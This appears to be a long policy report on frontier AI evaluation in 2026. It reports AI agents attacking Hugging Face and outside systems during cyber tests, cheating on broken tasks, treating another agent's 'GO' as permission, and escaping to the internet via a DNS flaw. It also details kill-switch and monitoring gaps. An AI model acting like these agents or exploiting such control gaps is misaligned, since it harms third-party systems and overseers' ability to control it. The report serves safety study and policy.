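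OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, so outsiders have reason to repeat it, but an effect that large is unlikely to disappear entirely.

The opposing view is that the set-up only revealed what the models were disposed to do. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. OpenAI found a plausible origin for this behavior in a training run that contributed to the research model. Complex cheating of this kind became more common during the run, and training then reinforced it. The habit of leaving messages may have come from exercises in which OpenAI taught agents to work together.

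Some agents read the same message board but refused to take part, and one tried to stop others from moving private data. Such dispositions depend on circumstances, including what other agents say. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a "GO" from another agent as permission.

In the two most useful comparisons, the behaviour became far rarer when OpenAI changed the set-up but kept the model, and when Anthropic changed the model but kept the situation. Three other models placed in Mythos 5's position mostly did not attack, so the incidents were not only faults of set-up. An open connection or a broken task explains why an agent had the opportunity and the motive to attack, but not why Mythos 5 attacked so much more often than the others.

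Even a large cut in how often a model misbehaves can leave a serious risk when many agents run at once. Suppose a model attacks outside systems in 1 of 50 runs, and better instructions cut this to 1 in 5,000. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one attacks would still be about one in five. One agent's discovery can also spread to others, as it did to hundreds in July. AISI concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

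### The pauses

All three organisations stopped some of their work. AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests in August and resumed most of its evaluations at the end of September. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and five days later stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it announced a wider slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the incident and early signs of how well its next model, Astra, could hack. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release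 for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer.

On 20 September, two months after OpenAI locked down its research network, a model in training used an error in the system that translates website names into addresses to get limited internet access. Engineers had been looking for this kind of flaw. After the incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

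### AISI's rebuilt environment

In August, AISI planned to keep some closely controlled internet access in its cyber ranges so that the tests would stay realistic, but it ended up going further. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes four changes AISI made with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

Agents in cyber tests no longer get internet access. Two network barriers separate them from the outside, so a mistake in one is not enough to give them access. AISI monitors runs in real time. Before a run, staff check that the task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

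Removing internet access reduces realism the most, because an agent that fails in a sealed range might succeed online. It also makes trends harder for AISI to track, since scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. AISI can recover some of the lost realism by installing more tools in advance. Using two barriers doesn't reduce realism further, but they protect AISI only if their faults are independent. If the same engineer sets up both from the same template, one misunderstanding can make both fail.

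Live monitoring changes the test little as long as it does not interrupt legitimate attacks. Avoiding such interruptions is easier in a sealed range, because any attempt to contact an outside address is out of scope and a simple network alarm can catch it. Judging an agent's intentions from its reasoning is harder, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several of the properties this depends on are weakening. Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run that a monitor cuts short, the same choice they face with cheating.

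The checks before each run remove the impossible tasks that seem to have encouraged misconduct. Evaluators who want to study such misconduct can still create those conditions in a full simulation, as AISI did with Astra.

AISI's next major cyber result involved a misconfigured router in Zero Energy. The router put nobody at risk, but it let the models reach protected machines without first taking over the outer ones, Help Net Security reported. Checking that the intended route worked would not have revealed this shortcut.

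Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have immediately flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI incident. An outside evaluator benefits from those systems only if the developer can watch the evaluator's tests, which conflicts with keeping the tasks secret. The evaluator could instead run the developer's monitoring software on its own machines, if the developer will share it. Otherwise the evaluator has to build its own, which smaller evaluators will find hard to afford.

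### OpenAI's layers

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out protections for three stages: research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家, the company believes the Hugging Face incident showed that it could not rely on sandboxes alone to restrain capable models. OpenAI now combines sandboxes with alignment training, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring, because it assumes that any one of these may fail.

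During research, OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, inside restricted sandboxes and virtual machines with further barriers at the edges of the network and the cloud account. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

A system called Control Room enforces the stop. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job receives an identification number, which it must send with every request for model output. The servers that run the model check with Control Room whether the job still has permission. After a person or a monitor ends the job, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the servers briefly store Control Room's answers to cope with the number of requests. If Control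 Room breaks down, the servers refuse all requests.

OpenAI put the check there because hundreds of research programs change constantly and it could not trust each one to shut itself down correctly. The check cuts off access to the model, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may continue afterward. A script that an agent had already started could presumably continue too, contained only by the network barriers. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no figures on false alarms.

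The 35 seconds also begin only when someone gives the order. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to halt the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may matter more than the speed of the switch, because on 27 June people looked at an alert, correctly traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue.

Research jobs in which agents use a model must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead of the new controls as substantial.

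OpenAI gives up realism mainly at the research stage, where a model can no longer practise on the live web or show what it would do there. It regains some realism during internal use, when employees may connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this point and relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring. A model therefore first uses the open internet while doing real work for OpenAI's staff, often before any outside evaluator has tested it.

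## What evaluators have learned and how much of it lasts

AISI's rebuilt test environment is evidence that evaluators learn from running tests, though in this case they learned from a mistake that could have done serious harm. Some of what evaluators learn stays with the people who run the tests, and the rest is in software, records of past tests, and working relations with developers. Some of this knowledge is more likely to outlast a particular team than the rest. If the British government closed AISI, other evaluators would still have its software, but most of its arrangements with developers would end.

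### People

AISI's website gives two undated counts of its technical staff: over 30, probably the older count, and over 100. If the team grew from about 30 to about 100, at least 70 or so of its members joined after the smaller count. Fast growth therefore increases what an institute can do but lowers the average experience of its staff.

AISI had to change how the civil service hires in order to grow like this. British departments normally recruit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI asked for help in 2024 because candidates in its field expected to go from application to first day in about a week. The Commission let AISI fill certain kinds of role as exceptions to this rule, provided that it held technical and behavioural interviews and reported on its use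 of the scheme. The Commission has since extended the method to other organisations, so this administrative lesson would last even if AISI closed.

AISI also adds a large allowance to civil service pay. An advert reposted by Jobijoba offers £145,000 for a senior post, including a technical allowance of £76,230. If a future government withdrew the allowance, the package would shrink by more than half. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports other obstacles: rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and security clearance can shut out experts who have not lived long in Britain.

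Turnover affects whether skill lasts more than team size does, but headcounts don't measure it. A team that loses 20% of its members each year has about half of its original members left after three years, and one that loses 30% has about half left after two. Some departures are planned, since the Commission describes these exceptions as a way to obtain specialist skills for a fixed period.

Turnover at the top of the American institute, CAISI, is easier to follow. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as its director. Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* adds that the White House acted after realising Burns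 had worked for Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration.

CAISI can't have lost much accumulated knowledge when it lost a director who had served for four days. The damage to recruitment may be greater. AISI advertises that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and few people outside such companies have worked closely on frontier models. A government that rules out people with this background has far fewer candidates to choose from. Former employees do have a conflict of interest, because they may favour their old company or hold a grudge against it, but an institute can manage this with rules on shareholdings and on who works on which model.

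The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and still held both posts in November.

Directors don't run the tests, however. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April, the month Burns left and Fall arrived. Losing testing staff would be more serious. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) mentions departures from the centre but gives no number. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to transfer three senior officials. A White House official justified the plan by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The transfer would bring the officials' experience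 closer to where decisions are made, but leave the testing team with less of their time.

CAISI also has little money to hire replacements. ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11 million and reports a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027, in a budget that would cut the rest of NIST heavily. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $11 million pays for 44 people and leaves nothing for computing.

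AISI has had more money, but it has also been reorganised. In 2026 the new British government abolished the department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the centre of government. In Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, the peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that an organisation of this kind would take 12 months to set up, which is equivalent to three generations of frontier models. His worry was reasonable, but the move doesn't seem to have stopped AISI's work for long. It had rebuilt its test environment by October and reported results from a new range in December.

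If AISI closed, its researchers would probably find jobs with developers or non-profits, which already compete for them. They would keep their individual skills, but the government would lose that expertise, and people who had learned to work as a team would scatter.

### Tools

AISI's software is more likely to outlast the institute, because Inspect is open source and many outsiders know it well. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect, and the companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, also founded another organisation, Meridian Labs. Somebody would still have to maintain the code, since a harness stops working properly when developers change how programs connect to their models.

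Apollo Research retired its own evaluation framework after trying Inspect for three months, and now builds all its new tests on Inspect. It said that some of Inspect's features "would take us months to build ourselves", particularly the secure sandboxes for agents. METR built its Hawk platform on Inspect and contributes to the code. AISI says that other government institutions also use Inspect, and AISI had earlier helped CAISI adopt the sandboxing plugins. AISI chose which endorsements to publish, so they are bound to be favourable, but Apollo's decision to give up a working system is better evidence of Inspect's value than praise.

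Many ready-made evaluations exist, but they are of limited use for testing frontier models. Most use open benchmarks, whose questions a model may have seen in training and on which the best models may already score near the maximum. A new team can download Inspect and run one of these tests within a day, but it would still lack AISI's private ranges and the judgement needed to decide whether a surprising success was cheating.

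AISI released the Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026 to write down more of what its engineers know. It had observed that teams tend to build the infrastructure around their tests from scratch and rarely document it. Besides the harness and the isolation rules, the Playbook covers "Connect", a layer between researchers and model companies that records calls to the models and controls their cost. "Run" is the platform that gives researchers a machine, data and computing power, and "Scale" covers running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. Another institute can copy the whole design or only the parts it lacks.

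A document like this saves newcomers many months, but it goes out of date. AISI calls the Playbook a snapshot and promises updates. It was written in June, so it could not include the lessons of the July incident, after which AISI rebuilt its test environment.

Widespread use of one tool can also spread errors. Suppose Inspect had a bug that cut off long outputs before the agent could read them. AISI, METR and Apollo would all record scores that were too low, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A team with its own harness would get a higher score, and someone would probably investigate the difference. Evaluators lost one such check when Apollo retired its own framework.

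However, many people read and use Inspect's code, so they are more likely to notice an ordinary bug, and one fix reaches everyone who updates. For security flaws and crashes, a shared tool is probably better than several little-used ones. A shared tool is risky when an error produces plausible scores. Evaluators can reduce this risk with fairly little effort by rerunning a sample of their most important tests on a second harness, such as the developer's own.

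Inspect is already close to a de facto standard among the outside groups that test frontier agents. AISI has required a supplier of cyber ranges to make them compatible with Inspect, which gives other suppliers a reason to do the same. As a team builds up tests in the Inspect format, switching to another framework becomes harder. But Inspect standardises how a test runs much more than what the result means. Two teams using it can report very different scores for the same model if they set different token budgets, instructions and rules on cheating.

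### Records of past tests

Old test transcripts became more valuable in 2026, when Anthropic and AISI began searching theirs for misconduct by agents. They could not have done this with scores alone. An institute that keeps full transcripts can later check for behaviour that nobody knew to look for at the time, provided that future researchers can still open the files and understand the set-up.

Other evaluators could read about the methods used in the joint tests of 2024. But the British and American teams each ran their own tests, so the results can't show whether the two teams would have reached the same conclusion from the same task.

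Governments have since tried to agree on how to do such work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it began in November 2024, and Britain became its coordinator when the members changed the name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the members announced agreement in February 2026 on several principles, including reproducibility and transparency. They had not settled what information evaluators should share.

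The first full guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can score. Some of its advice reflects evaluators' past mistakes. For example, it recommends scoring answers the same way for every model but allows the prompts and settings used to produce them to differ, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Evaluators who change the prompts between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

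The guide also recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It warns that automation draws evaluators towards testing what a machine can easily mark, at the expense of what they wanted to know. Capture-the-flag exercises have this weakness.

But the guide leaves out much of what pre-release testers have found hardest. It does not cover how to build a new test, interpret results or attack a model's safeguards. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agent tests, including how to configure sandboxes. A new institute could follow the guide carefully and still leave a test range connected to the internet. The members plan to give agents particular attention in later guides, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

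The guide does show that written work can stay in use despite trouble at the institution that produced it. It draws heavily on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and the Network completed the guide in the month that CAISI lost its second director of the year. New staff at any of the ten members can read both documents without knowing who wrote them.

Unpublished records help far fewer people. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter asking the administration to allow publication where possible, citing reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. A presidential order of 2 June had already called for a classified process to measure the cyber skills of advanced models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share the assessments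 with developers and researchers.

CAISI did later publish an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted in July that CAISI revealed little about how it evaluated models even when it published results. By November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Some secrecy is justified, to keep tasks out of training data and attack methods away from criminals. The NSA also has expertise in cybersecurity that CAISI could use. But when methods are kept secret, other evaluators may not learn that a certain set-up produced false successes, and may repeat the error. An institute can often describe such a fault without revealing the task.

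In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute proposes a compromise of this kind. Evaluators would clearly state the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous datasets and the details of successful jailbreaks. A colleague would have most of what they need to judge a result but could not repeat the test exactly, so a few cleared outsiders would still have to check the most sensitive findings.

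If CAISI closed, anyone could still use the documents it had published. Its classified results would also remain, perhaps for decades, but only cleared officials could learn from them, and those officials might not know which old files were worth opening.

### Relations with developers

Evaluators' working relationships with AI companies are the least durable part of what they have built, because people on both sides can leave and the companies can change their minds. These relationships matter most when time is short. SecureBio got GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals repaired before the release, which a team could not have done if it first had to find the right engineer and negotiate a confidentiality agreement.

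Written agreements cover some of AISI's work with developers. In November 2025 it began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. Beaumont wrote that the British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere also commit the companies to working with AISI. He attributed the developers' continued cooperation to the rigour of AISI's tests. That is plausible, but companies also gain goodwill by cooperating with a government.

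A memorandum can survive a change of staff, but a newcomer can't learn from it which engineer will answer a question at night or how frank that engineer will be. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, it could name another contact, but outsiders would have to build trust again. Embedded evaluators may form more of these working relationships, and lose more of them if the placement ends.

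Politics can also disturb the relationship. In June 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, NDTV reported, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department. A developer may be less willing to volunteer a worrying result to an institute whose parent department can take the developer's models off the market. That is an inference from incentives. The relationship did not collapse, since Financial Express still listed Anthropic in July among the companies working with CAISI.

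If a testing programme ended, its agreements would lose their purpose and its access to unreleased models would stop. Former staff could keep their contacts, but they would no longer have a government's authority to receive secrets. A successor programme would have to negotiate new agreements with each company, and the companies might offer less.

### Skills that go out of date

Experience can make evaluators worse at their job when they keep applying a lesson that no longer holds. AISI did this when it continued to allow internet access that it had judged acceptable for earlier models. Someone with no experience of those models might have been more cautious.

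Some evaluation skills become outdated faster than others. A prompt that gets the best performance from one model may not help with the next, and a jailbreak stops working once the developer blocks it. A token budget that was generous in 2025 was too small a year later. Solving a task before judging an agent's failure on it remains good practice with any model, as does reading transcripts before believing a score, although evaluators may need software to keep up with the volume.

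These general habits are also the easiest to write down, but applying them takes practice. Finding unintended routes through a network, for example, takes practice as well as a checklist. Even after AISI tightened its checks, it published results from a range with a misconfigured router.

International guidance develops more slowly than the models. The Network took about 20 months from its founding to complete its first guide. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 32-fold in that period. The guide remains useful because good measurement practice changes more slowly than the models, but with models improving at that pace, the Network can't wait for a settled consensus before it gives advice on agents.

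### What a secure sandbox costs a small evaluator

Small evaluators can use free software and free guides, but a dangerous-capability test also needs separate machines, tight network controls, live monitoring and people who can respond to an alarm. Much of that cost is the same however many tests an evaluator runs. If a secure environment cost £1 million a year to operate, an institute that ran 20 evaluations a year would pay £50,000 for each, while one that ran two would pay £500,000 for each, before paying for any model use.

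The Network's guide acknowledges that outside evaluators often have few resources, and says it is an open question whether using a version of a test that needs less computing power is good practice. For hacking tests, the experiments with token budgets suggest that it isn't when the aim is to rule out a dangerous skill.

In a contribution that AISI describes, the French institute INESIA suggests that evaluators with limited means begin with the decision they want to inform and ask which results would change it. They can then run a light test and go further only if it gives a signal. This is reasonable for most purposes, but the light test has to be sensitive enough to detect the danger, and even a short test may be unsafe to run in a weak sandbox.

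A few bodies are likely to keep most of the experience. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert from the autumn of 2026, describes the institute as the largest and best-funded team in the world dedicated to understanding the risks of advanced AI. METR is also well funded for a non-profit. Such teams see more unreleased models and learn faster than ten small ones would. But a budget cut or a bad political decision at one of them could remove a large part of the world's experience at once.

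Institutes can share facilities to reduce that risk. A smaller member of the Network could design a test and have AISI run it in a secure range, which would cost far less than building another. The smaller institute would learn about task design and interpretation, but not how to keep a range secure. Staff exchanges would help it learn that. CAISI has invited people who apply through NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* to join as guest researchers as well as employees, so at least one institute has a way to host exchange staff.

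### How to measure evaluators' skill

The numbers of staff, contributors and models tested show how much evaluators do but not how well they do it. More people or better software could let AISI test more models each year even if its judgement had not improved. The number of flaws it finds is not a much better measure, since it also depends on how many flaws the developers left.

A direct study could give several teams the same frozen version of a model, the same tasks and the same two weeks. Each team would choose its own prompts and settings, as it would before a release. Suppose that every team makes 100 independent runs and that the true success rate is near 50%. Chance alone would then give the teams' scores a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 12 points, the part due to differences between the teams is

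√(12² − 5²) ≈ 10.9 points.

In that case, a published score would depend more on who ran the test than on luck, and extra runs by the same team would hardly help. If the observed spread were close to 5 points, readers could be much more confident that another competent team would report a similar result.

Teams that share a tool can share its errors, so they can agree and still be wrong. To catch this, the organisers would need to know some of the right answers. They could plant a forgotten password in one range, break a task in another and leave others sound, then count how many faults each team finds and how often it reports one that isn't there. They could also compare each team's best score with the highest that anyone achieves on the same model, to measure how much of the model's ability the team's elicitation missed.

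To find out whether skill lasts, the organisers would repeat the exercise a year later with a new model and new faults. They could compare a team that had kept its members with one that had lost half, and a new team using the Playbook with a new team working without it. The comparisons would be rough because few teams exist, but a large difference would still show whether written guidance can replace experienced colleagues.

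The teams should fix their methods in advance, so that nobody can adjust an analysis after seeing another team's score. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, an initiative that works much like a pre-registered protocol and is meant to build agreement on evaluation practices. The Network already has members with different levels of experience, and its guide provides a common scoring rule. If the teams used an open-weight model, they could run the study without asking any developer for access.

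## Whether testing arrangements can stay provisional

Evaluators can keep learning from unreleased models only while they have access to them, and most access arrangements are voluntary or temporary. Governments have a reason to keep them that way. If they regulate a technology early, they don't yet understand it, but if they wait, companies and officials may become too used to existing practice to change it. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. The danger in waiting is lock-in, when a testing rule, tool or institution has become too hard to change even when it no longer fits.

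Provisional testing can work if the government learns from it and can then change or end it. Financial regulators have tried this for ten years with regulatory sandboxes.

### Ten years of financial sandboxes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first sandbox for financial technology in 2015 and opened it to applications in 2016. A selected firm can launch, say, a new payment service on a limited scale, with fewer rules and less risk of enforcement, while the regulator watches. More than 50 countries have copied the idea. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reviews research on the sandboxes' results.

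The evidence is strongest on the benefits to firms. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, studied how well firms in the British sandbox raised capital, survived and obtained patents. In 2024 they concluded that the sandbox helped young firms raise money and innovate. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, firms in the sandbox raised significantly more capital after entry than comparable firms outside it.

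The reason sandbox firms raised more money is less clear. The regulator's guidance may have made their legal position more certain, which investors value. But the BIS economists could not rule out that investors treated admission as an endorsement by the regulator. If they did, the sandbox may partly have moved money from other firms to those the regulator chose. Suppose investors move £5 million from a rival to a sandbox firm. A comparison of the two would show a £10 million advantage for the sandbox firm, although total investment hasn't changed.

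Researchers know much less about what regulators gained. Allen points out that the studies measure capital and patents, not whether supervision improved. The FCA's own 2017 assessment listed four successes, three of which mainly benefited the firms. Hardly anyone has checked how much regulators learned, but Allen gives reasons to expect patchy learning. Because firms apply voluntarily, regulators learn nothing about those that already comply with the rules or those that claim the rules don't apply to them. A regulator that has picked a firm also has a stake in its success, so it may come to see the product as the firm does and be reluctant to share what it knows with other regulators.

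The schemes also needed more resources than regulators expected. Allen cites a 2019 report by the office of a United Nations adviser on finance and a Cambridge research centre, in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated what they would need. The report concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. International testing was harder still. When a network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once, 38 applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not run a second round.

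The clearest warning that temporary arrangements can become permanent comes from Canada, where provincial regulators admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to a sandbox. The law professor Doug Sarro found that the regulators went on supervising these platforms with sandbox tools long after the platforms had nominally left. The regulators also hadn't learned to anticipate new risks, and tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from the securities business or after it had caused serious, public harm. This case from one industry in one country shows that a sandbox can become permanent by habit, but not how often that happens.

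Allen has criticised regulatory sandboxes for years and opposes relaxing rules for AI firms, but her point about the missing evidence doesn't depend on those views. The BIS economists, who were more favourable, also cautioned that their results did not necessarily mean that sandboxes benefit society as a whole.

### Sandboxes for AI products

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires member states to set up AI sandboxes or take part in joint ones. A company developing a system to screen job applicants, for example, could agree a plan with its national authority that covers the aims, timetable, methods and safeguards of a test. The authority can't fine the company for breaking the Act during the test as long as the company follows the authority's guidance in good faith, but the company still has to compensate anyone it harms. Afterwards, the company can use the test records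 to help show that its product complies.

Few companies have been able to try this. The Regulatory Review reports that in May 2026, when only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, EU negotiators agreed to move the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. Once the sandboxes exist, national authorities will have to send the EU's AI Office annual reports on results, incidents and lessons. If the authorities are candid about failures, these reports should provide some of the kind of evidence that researchers lack on financial sandboxes.

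Other countries have more experience, and the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* collects accounts from seven of them. Spain's AI supervision agency is the best example of a regulator that learned something. It ran a pilot based on the AI Act and in December 2025 published guidance that drew on it. Singapore's pilot brought together 17 organisations that used AI and 16 specialist testers. One chatbot handled English questions safely but gave away confidential information when a tester asked in Mandarin. A company can fix that fault, and other regulators can look for it. Korea has run regulatory experiments in many sectors but still finds it hard to turn the results into better rules. The OECD also notes that regulators have trouble measuring what a sandbox has achieved.

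In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let AI companies apply for renewable two-year waivers from federal rules. Canada's experience is a reason to look closely at the renewals, because officials may find it easier to keep extending a waiver than to decide on a permanent rule.

These schemes mostly test a product against existing rules. A pre-release test of a frontier model is meant to find out whether the model can do something dangerous, often before any rule sets how much danger is acceptable. The developer also gets no legal relief in return. The findings about capital therefore have little bearing on frontier testing, but the findings about regulators are relevant. An institute that tests models by agreement also can test only the models of companies that volunteer, and it depends on their goodwill.

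### CAISI's agreements

American arrangements for testing frontier models have changed several times in 2026. In May the Commerce Department announced that its testing centre, CAISI, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as related research. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

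CAISI has weak legal foundations. It grew out of a 2023 executive order, and its agreements are voluntary. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration had scrapped AI security reviews as too burdensome. It reconsidered after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. CAISI kept testing models in the meantime, but the reversal shows how easily government policy on AI security can change.

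Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that CAISI would need to "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". CAISI had not done so by May, and NIST later removed its press release about the agreements from its website.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed a separate order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

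Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to create a classified benchmark for hacking skill and set its threshold. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming skill in biology could stay below the threshold.

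An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness and then shortened the period. Thirty days may not be enough for the deepest assessments, according to AISI's 2024 estimates.

The order does not make developers wait for approval. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or permit requirements. If the agencies found a severe danger on the last day, they could warn the developer and prepare defences, but the order gives them no power to stop the release.

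The agencies also have to keep the threshold up to date. If they set it in August 2026 at the level of that month's best model, even open-weight models would have crossed it by March 2027, because those models have recently trailed the frontier by four to seven months. The agencies would then have to review nearly every new model or raise the threshold. Raising it would exempt models as capable as the ones they used to review, which makes sense only if defences have improved since.

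Outsiders cannot check how the agencies handle this. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the framework by its August deadline. More than a month later, the White House had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government has good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, but those reasons don't obviously extend to the framework's procedures.

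### The White House Accord and later guidance

On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary and concerned with internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Accord and CAISI's agreements cover different groups of companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among CAISI's five partners in May, while Microsoft was a partner but did not sign.

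The Accord began without a published timetable for some of its main promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that officials and signatories agreed on at their 3 December meeting. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for keeping models out of systems they should not access. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

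These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. But an auditor that a company hires and pays is no substitute for a government test, and the companies write their own internal standards. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' progress. The Accord has had some effect, however. ITPro reported that OpenAI cited it in November when announcing agreements with four outside evaluators.

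The Accord may not stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

Federal agencies have also issued guidance on accidents during testing. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices, which the National Law Review summarised. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, excluding actions that an attacker causes, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. They advise companies to expect agents to often find and exploit faults in a test environment, and to resume work after an incident only when company leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment.

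The agencies can revise guidance like this quickly if the definition works badly, for example because companies can't tell whether an agent was acting on hidden instructions. Meanwhile, companies will build their alarms and records around the current wording even though it is voluntary, and the more they invest in it, the more they will resist a change.

### The binding laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, lets companies design their own ways of managing risk but requires them to publish these and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as an answer to the dilemma of when to regulate. If the state acts too soon, it may entrench ineffective rules, and if it waits, people may suffer serious harm. SB 53 is meant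 to produce evidence that later laws can draw on.

California's SB 53 requires companies to disclose some information but leaves testing mostly to them. The state can seek fines, but companies don't need its approval to release a model. Starting in 2027, the state's technology department is also to recommend updates to the law's main definitions each year.

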